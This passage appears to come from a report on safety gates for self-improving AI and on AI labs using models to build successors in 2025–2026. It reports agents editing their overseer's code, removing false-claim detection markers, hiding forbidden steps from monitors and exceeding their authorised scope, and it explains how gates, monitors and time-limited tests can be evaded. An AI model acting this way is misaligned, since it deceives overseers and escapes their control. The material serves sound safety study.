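Scrivens first considers gates that are classifiers. A classifier measures some features of a change, turns them into a score and accepts the change if the score is high enough. He assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that an unsafe change can get any score that a safe one can. In his main example, the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, and the average safe change scores one standard deviation higher than the average unsafe one, a distance called the separation.

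Suppose the agent proposes a million changes and the δ values may add up to at most 1. The classifier does best by spreading this budget evenly, which allows δ = 10^-6 at each step. A good change then passes with probability

TPR = Φ(Φ^-1(10^-6) + 1) ≈ 8.7 × 10^-5

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ^-1 is its inverse. If only one unsafe change in a million may pass, the cutoff must be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe change, so only about 87 safe changes in a million pass. Scrivens compares this with a verifier, a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe, and attributes about 500,000 acceptances to the verifier.

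The number of good changes the classifier can accept grows much more slowly than the number of proposals, because the same budget has to cover more steps. It accepts at most 9.2 good changes from 100 proposals, 32.7 from 10,000 and 87.2 from a million.

A budget of 1 also allows a lot of risk. If all million proposals were unsafe, the classifier would again have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a budget of about 0.01, and the classifier would then accept only about two good changes in a million.

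Scrivens also proves a result about endless chains. If δ(n) shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, no classifier can meet both conditions. The proof rests on the inequality

TPR(n) ≤ C × δ(n)^β

where C is a constant that depends on the overlap and β is a number below 1. If β is close enough to 1, then p × β is also above 1, so the TPR values have a finite sum as well. The result does not cover every way of spending the budget. When δ(n) shrinks more slowly, as 1/(n × (ln n)^2), the total risk is finite and a classifier may still accept good changes forever, as Scrivens acknowledges. The limit of 87 in the example holds however the classifier spends its budget.

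The paper is a single-author preprint. The inequality is standard, and Scrivens claims novelty only for applying it to a sequence of self-modifications.

### How far the result depends on the separation

The example changes completely when safe and unsafe changes are easier to tell apart. The following figures use the same formula, with a million proposals and a budget of 1:

| Separation | Good changes accepted per million |
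|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 226,000 |
| 5 | 597,000 |

At a separation of 5, the classifier accepts more changes than the verifier, so it matters which separations are realistic. Scrivens cites measurements between 0.059 and 0.091 in three physical control systems, and separations that small would make classifiers almost useless. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), used artificial data with larger separations. Over 500 steps, the verifier accepted 33 times as many changes as the best possible classifier at a separation of 1, but only 5.3 times as many at a separation of 2.

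Developers can increase the separation by testing more. If one test separates safe from unsafe changes by one standard deviation, the average of 25 independent tests separates them by five, because averaging reduces the random spread by a factor of √25. A new test adds information. Scrivens argues that combining several classifiers doesn't help, since the combination is also a classifier, but this applies to classifiers that all examine the same features. Making the tests independent is harder than adding more of them. If all 25 miss the same kind of fault, developers learn little more from running them all than from running one.

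The main theorems also assume stationarity, meaning that the mix of safe and unsafe proposals stays the same at every step. A chain of successors is unlikely to satisfy this. Later agents may propose safer changes, or they may learn what the gate tests and propose unsafe changes that pass. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions under stricter conditions. He also says that the limit for a finite number of steps does not require stationarity, but his formula uses a single separation for every step.

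Chains in actual experiments have also been far shorter than a million steps. The Mendel Gödel Machine made 24 modifications in its main search. With 24 proposals and a budget of 0.1, a classifier would accept about one good change at a separation of 1 and about 15 at a separation of 3. A well-tested gate could therefore be useful for a short chain. Scrivens agrees that a classifier may be adequate for up to about 100 proposals if the budget is generous.

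### A verifier that accepts only small changes

Scrivens's verifier starts from a controller that people have already shown to be safe, such as one that steers a machine around obstacles. Let m be the closest the machine comes to an obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios. Let L be a limit on how far its path can shift for each unit of change in the controller's parameters. The verifier accepts a new controller only if its distance from the original is less than

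r = m / L

The path then shifts by less than m, so the machine cannot hit anything in those scenarios. The gate only measures a distance, so it needs no simulation.

In the companion paper, a controller with 240 parameters had m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, which gives a radius of r = 0.0073. All 200 random changes within this radius were safe. But the sum of the TPR values counts accepted changes, not improvement. Half a million accepted controllers could all lie within 0.0073 of the first one, and perhaps none would be noticeably better. To move beyond the radius, developers have to prove that a new controller is safe and measure a new radius from it, which is the demanding work that the gate was supposed to avoid. For four language-model designs, Scrivens calculates that only 2.3 to 11.6 ordinary training updates fit within the radius, with the fewest for the largest design.

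Measuring each update from the latest accepted version would be unsafe without a new proof. Over 80 small updates, recursive self-distillation made Phi-4 comply with most harmful requests, and a gate that checked only the size of each update could have accepted every one.

The verifier also weakens the comparison's assumption that safe and unsafe changes overlap. If the proof is correct, every change within distance r of the original controller is safe, so these changes can overlap with unsafe ones only in the features that the classifier measures. A classifier that also measured this distance could apply the same rule and do as well as the verifier. The difference between the two gates therefore seems to come from the information each uses about a change.

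Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by changing 147,456 added weights. He counted a version as safe if its error in predicting text stayed below twice the original level. All 50 sampled changes inside the radius met this standard, but so did 92 of 100 outside it. The gate's acceptance rate was 35%, which would mean about 352,000 acceptances in a million instead of 500,000. He estimated L from samples, so the guarantee holds only if the estimate is high enough. The guarantee also covers only error in predicting text. Nobody can calculate a radius for honesty, because there is no known way to measure a model's distance from its first dishonest answer.

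### Why no gate can recognise every improvement

No verifier without these restrictions can read every proposed agent and always decide correctly whether it is safe. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. For any property of what programs do, no procedure can always decide correctly whether a given program has it, unless all programs have it or none do.

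A perfect safety checker is impossible because it would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. For any program M, one can write an agent that first runs M and then deletes its user's files. The agent is harmful only if M stops, so a perfect checker would reveal whether M stops.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this kind of reasoning to a gate that compares a current agent with a proposed successor. They call the gate sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

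Suppose there is such a gate. Let the current agent score 0, and let a successor score 1 if it prints "1" and 0 otherwise. A standard theorem of Kleene's allows a program to obtain its own source code, so someone can write a successor that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on itself.
2. If the gate accepts it, it prints "0".
3. If the gate rejects it, it prints "1".

This successor is no better than the current agent if the gate accepts it, and is an improvement if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The same argument applies to safety and to any other score that depends only on what the program does.

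A gate that makes random choices also cannot keep its chance of error at or below one third on every proposal. Hiding the gate's code can prevent a particular agent from building the successor that the gate misjudges, but that successor still exists, and an agent may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorem covers only fully automatic gates, so it does not apply to a gate that consults a person, though people would not necessarily judge better.

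Moser and colleagues concede that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Their second theorem shows that even an easier task, finding just one improvement among the proposals, is impossible for a gate in general. Their paper names no journal or conference, but they have published versions of their three main proofs for the proof-checking program Lean.

### Time limits bring back a guarantee, but a weaker one

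Real gates run each candidate for a limited time. If there are finitely many candidates, a gate can test them all and will find any that scores higher within the limit. The troublesome successor can no longer finish in time, because it has to run the gate, which takes longer than the limit for any one candidate.

The guarantee now covers only the score within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show how badly this can mislead. In their construction, each version answers one more task quickly and gives up on another that it used to answer slowly. With six tasks, the chain looks like this:

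| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate correctly measures a higher score at every step, but the agent gets worse each time. No version tries to deceive the gate. The example is artificial, but a safety test could have the same weakness if it lasts an hour and the agent's bad behaviour begins after two hours. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. In this example, any test long enough for the slow answers to finish would expose the decline.

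### Proofs about restricted designs

These theorems concern gates that must handle every possible program, so people can still prove things about a program they designed to be easy to reason about. A gate can also be sound if it doesn't have to be complete. For example, it could require a proof with every proposal and check the proof with a simple program, as in the Gödel machine. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements, but it never accepts a false one if its axioms are true. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such a gate either, since each proof concerns one particular successor.

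A gate can always check properties that don't depend on behaviour, such as whether a program is longer than 10,000 lines or whether the update changed a certain file. Other properties are guaranteed by a part of the system that never changes. Suppose an agent controls a water pump and may rewrite its planning code freely, but its commands go through a short fixed program that limits the flow to five litres a minute. As long as no command can bypass that program, engineers can prove that no successor will exceed the limit, even if they know nothing about the planning code.

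*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, is more pessimistic. It applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether a safety property will survive a system's next self-modification, and concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving. It treats devices like the pump's flow limit as sacrifices of generality. The limit does make the pump less general, since no successor can choose a higher flow, but that is acceptable for a pump. A similar limit would be much harder to find for an agent that writes software or gives advice, because the same action can be helpful or harmful depending on the circumstances.

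### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

The flow limit works only if the agent cannot edit the program that enforces it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang give a general argument for this in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (preprint, July 2026). They prove that a program that can read and rewrite all of its own source code can reach any other source code through a series of modifications.

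The program can even replace the part of itself that does the rewriting. It stores the new part as data, changes its settings so that the next version starts from the new part, and then overwrites the old one. No safety rule in the source code is therefore permanent. An evaluator in the same code cannot protect the rule, because the program can rewrite the evaluator first. Both the rule and the evaluator must be kept where the program cannot change them.

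The proof shows that such a series of changes exists, but not that an agent would choose it. To show that every program is reachable, it uses an evaluator that accepts every change. A stricter evaluator might reject the necessary changes for a long time. Experiments suggest the concern is still practical. SICA could edit the code of its own overseer, and an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments removed the markers researchers used to detect false claims.

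Write access can also be indirect. An agent that cannot edit the gate may be able to edit a settings file that the gate reads, or the test results before they reach it. Developers therefore have to protect everything the gate's decision depends on.

### What an outside boundary can protect

Even a perfect boundary protects only what lies beyond it:

| Kept outside the agent's write access | What this secures | What can still go wrong |
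|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent cannot use files or networks that are closed to it | It can misuse the access it has |
| Tests and evaluator | Every version faces the same standard | Versions can become good at passing these tests in particular |
| Logs | The agent cannot erase the record of its actions | The record may not explain why it acted |
| Saved versions | People can restore them | They may already contain the fault |

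Locking the evaluator does not determine what a successor learns. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the system that can edit its own procedure for making changes. They planted tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which programs normally refuse to trust. The system added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of evolution on tasks without the planted problem. A locked evaluator would not have prevented this if its tests rewarded skipping the check.

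Faults in a model's weights are harder to find because there is no instruction to read. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) worry about a successor that passes every behavioural test but has become harder to correct. They describe an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections and edits its learning rule so that corrections count for less. In an invented example where each update halves the influence of corrections, a correction has about 3% of its original effect after five updates. The agent may perform as well as before, so people might not discover the change until they need to correct it.

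A position paper published at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, proposes that gates also test how strongly an agent responds to a small batch of corrections. A gate could, for instance, correct a copy of the agent on ten examples and check whether its answers improve on similar ones. This would make part of a vague property, acceptance of correction, measurable, but it would not show whether the agent would let people retrain it when it had a chance to prevent them. The paper supports its argument with only a small artificial experiment.

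### What rollback restores

If a bad version passes the check, people can return to an earlier one. A complete rollback restores both the weights and the scaffold. Restoring only the weights would leave any harmful skill in the agent's memory, where the restored model could use it again.

Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't undo what the bad version did, such as sending private data to a stranger. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robots, since restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object it has broken. Rollback also doesn't remove copies of the fault elsewhere. If another model has trained on the bad version's output, that model may keep the fault after the bad version is gone.

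People also have to know how far back to go. Suppose they discover a fault in version 40 and have a test that detects it reliably. If the fault has been present in every version since it first appeared, they can find where it began in at most six tests by testing a version in the middle, discarding half the possibilities and repeating. This does not work for a property that declined a little in each version, because the fault did not begin in any single version. Going back far enough to restore the property would also discard many good updates.

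According to Pu and colleagues, an agent that can change its own rollback or auditing procedures may undermine later oversight. Keeping these procedures outside the agent's write access matters most once it resists correction and other repairs, because a rollback it cannot block would still work. However, someone has to notice that a rollback is needed, and an agent that wants to avoid correction has a reason to hide the fault.

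## AI companies using current models to build the next, 2025 to 2026

In most of the experiments described so far, an agent rewrote its own scaffold or researchers retrained a small open model. AI companies now use their strongest models to help make stronger ones. Current models write much of the code used to build their successors and help design experiments, generate training data and grade results. People still set the goals and direct the work, so agents are not yet building their successors on their own.

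### What current models contribute

The best-documented contribution is code. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers also merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

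Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. The answer depends on how much of the job is coding. As an invented example, suppose output is proportional to code^0.4 and the rest of the job is unchanged. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. With an exponent of 0.25, the factor is only 1.7. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with him, and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

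Anthropic also measures how well its models do particular jobs. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another test measures how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train a model 52 times as fast, since engineers have presumably already removed the easy inefficiencies from its real training code. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

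In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries the work forward under human supervision (level AL4 on the company's scale). The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, and a model might overrate work by models like itself. But a constant bias would inflate both figures, so it could not explain most of the rise. The definition of a unit of work is a larger source of uncertainty, because agents can easily start many small projects.

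### METR's study of Anthropic

A company could merge far more code without producing better models any sooner, so METR examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

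The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. After October 2025, Anthropic's models gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers also wrote that they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3, a wider range that reflects their overall judgment rather than a statistical calculation.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If this means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

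Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains, reporting in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain is not the whole company's. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had similarly found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

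Staff also told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, and that fully autonomous work would likely matter more soon. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

### A doubling that Anthropic had not yet found

Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was therefore literally correct but misleading.

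In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7. METR got a higher number partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The September and November findings therefore conflict less than they seem to, especially since METR's interval extends down to 1.5.

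The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. A few days before METR published its study, Anthropic amended the filing for its share offering and warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in such a filing, so this wording does not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it already had, based on her reading of her colleagues' report.

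METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

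In a November 2026 system card, OpenAI rated one of its models "High" for AI self-improvement. Under the company's 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research. The "High" rating is therefore consistent with METR's finding that AI was mostly assisting people.

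### Objections to the study

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to models, which it also uses in its own research.

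The estimate also varies with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It also depends on the baseline rate of progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rose by 8 points a year before October 2025 and by 15 points a year afterwards, a ratio of about 1.9. If 8 was unusually slow and 10 is normal, the ratio is only 1.5. METR itself said that the baseline might be low, and that its index consists of tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress on other tasks.

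A different objection concerns compute. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training, but Anthropic also needs compute to run experiments and to run the agents that assist its researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If the company also doubles its research compute so that it can test the extra ideas without delay, the factor is 2. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration in this model. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

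Whether this refutes METR depends on what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought the additional compute because its agents could use it, the compute is partly an effect of AI. But the distinction between more compute and better agents still matters for forecasts, because an acceleration that depends on compute could slow down if a company runs short of chips, power or money, even if its agents keep improving.

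The same equation also casts doubt on the staff polls. If everyone's labour had become 12 times as productive, progress would be nearly four times as fast without additional compute. That is about twice the acceleration METR measured.

### Automated alignment researchers

Faster development leaves people less time to examine each new model, unless safety research speeds up too. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents could do some of that research. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had the well-defined job of finding training methods that correct a specific fault in a small open model.

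The study covered ten faults. For each, the agents tried to improve the model on three to five safety benchmarks. The score for one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The total is the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% on three benchmarks give a total of 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that leaves even one benchmark at its baseline gets a total of zero.

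Each run went as follows:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five research agents then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the results so far, and chose a method to try.
3. The agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any result, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards.
4. Two automated monitors read the code. One looked for forbidden shortcuts, and the other checked that the code did what the paper described.
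5. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. A separate program scored the trained model. It disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
7. The agent posted its result for the others and started again in a fresh session, with only a file of notes as memory. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

The agents could not train the target on answers from Claude or any other frontier model, or use a larger model to generate data. Without this rule, an agent could have taught the target to imitate Claude, which would have shown only that Claude behaved better than a small model. The target might also have picked up Claude's faults. The rule also makes the experiment more relevant to bootstrapping, since the developers of the most capable model have no stronger model for it to imitate.

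The best method for each fault closed the following share of the gap:

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
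| Social bias | Lets a person's group determine what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

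These scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many attempts, usually between 150 and 220. The researchers therefore also measured each fault with another benchmark hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the original target, though the largest had only about 14 billion parameters.

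### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after six hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them either.

The contest was uneven because only the agents could test and revise their ideas, which they could do dozens of times. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose what to measure and agents search for methods. Cost also favours this arrangement. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

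In an early trial closer to real practice, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model came close to the released version's scores on the ten faults. One of the company's models thus helped make another safer, but the trial covered only those ten faults, and a finished model has to behave well in many other respects.

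The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% (about 38) in which they found agents cheating. A few agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. Evidently, an agent assigned to reduce deception could be deceptive about its own work. The true rate of cheating may be higher because the monitor that approved the code was also Claude Opus 4.8 and may miss the same problems as the agents.

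### When people have to judge the result

This experiment depended heavily on its benchmarks. For deception, the agents proposed 163 methods, and the benchmark scores showed which performed best. Without reliable scores, someone would have had to read the papers to choose among them.

Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue, in Chen and colleagues' summary, that automated research becomes dangerous where people judge the work badly, because an agent's errors can pass unnoticed. Chen and colleagues chose tasks with objective benchmarks partly for this reason. No such benchmark exists for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising agents more capable than their overseers, or for getting a model to report what it really knows.

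An invented example shows how much review quality matters. Suppose an agent produces 100 research conclusions, of which 20 are wrong, and reviewers accept every correct one. If they catch 90% of the errors, they accept 82 conclusions, two of which are wrong. If they catch 10%, they accept 98, of which 18 are wrong. The agent is equally good in both cases, and its record on tasks with good tests would not reveal the difference.

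Training could widen the gap. If developers reward an agent whenever reviewers accept its conclusions, it learns to produce conclusions they will accept. On measurable tasks these are mostly correct, but where reviewers are poor judges they also include convincing errors. Even an honest agent could produce such errors without intending to.

This difficulty complicates bootstrapping because the tasks most important to the argument by induction are among those that are hard to judge. Even if an agent reduces sycophancy on a benchmark, people may not know whether it can judge if its successor will accept correction. Success on well-understood faults is still valuable because it gives people more time to work on the others.

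### Handing the research over

Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) proposed a way for people to eventually stop checking everything themselves. Developers would first establish that agents can be trusted on short tasks, which people can evaluate well, and then extend that trust to longer ones. Trusted agents could eventually take over the safety work on their successors. Like Christiano's iterated amplification, the proposal breaks a large goal into steps small enough to justify.

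The main reply is that each step in such a chain requires trust that tests cannot establish. An agent might behave well on one-hour tasks because it has no opportunity to do lasting harm in an hour. Longer tasks also bring wider access and less supervision.

Even if the agent isn't deceptive, testing takes much more work as tasks get longer. Ten doublings in length turn a one-hour task into one of about 1,000 hours. To be 95% confident that an agent seriously misbehaves in fewer than 1% of tasks, developers need about 300 independent trials without a failure. If checking a task took as long as doing it, people would need 300,000 hours, or about 150 working years, to check 300 tasks of 1,000 hours each. Agents could do most of the checking, but then people would have to trust those agents.

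Gradual delegation can still be useful, because some long tasks break into parts that people can check, and a mistake in a research report does less harm if the agent cannot act on it. The reply is strongest for work that people cannot check in parts or easily undo, such as deciding how to train the next model.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, thinks people in the debate confuse weak and strong recursion. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he defines weak recursion as using a technology as a key input in making better versions of itself. For example, metalworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball knows of no historical case of strong recursion.

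Ball considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion. The study's central result concerns "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that people usually specify them. He opposes handing control of development to AI but would not ban its use as an input. Companies already rely on models for monitoring and alignment research, and a ban could make safety work much harder.

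The distinction helps show who is in control, but it is less useful for judging whether safety properties survive. A fault can pass through training data that a person ordered, or through code that a busy engineer approved without reading closely. In the recursive self-distillation experiments described earlier, people specified every step, and the models still lost most of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. When people direct the work, they have more chances to notice such a fault, provided they have the time and the right tests.

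The boundary between Ball's two categories is also gradual. Work that Claude "leads" under human supervision falls somewhere between them, and its share rose quickly in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. This projection is based on a short period of rapid growth, and the remaining tasks may be harder to automate, particularly if they involve deciding what is worth doing.

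### A version that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of its results in internal tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in those tests.

OpenAI rejected this version of the agent but reportedly kept its base model (a θ in the earlier notation) to train the next one. This is reasonable if the fault came from the later stages of training, because new training could then produce a better-behaved successor from the same base. If the fault came from the base model, the successor may inherit it. Further training might also hide the fault without removing it, so that the successor stays within its scope in the tests its predecessor failed but exceeds that scope elsewhere. It is unclear from the reports which of these is true.

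A check required only before public release also does not cover internal use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4. Such a model can write training code and grade experiments for months before any customer uses it. To protect the next version, a company would have to test a model before giving it that work, and again whenever it gets access to more of the training process.
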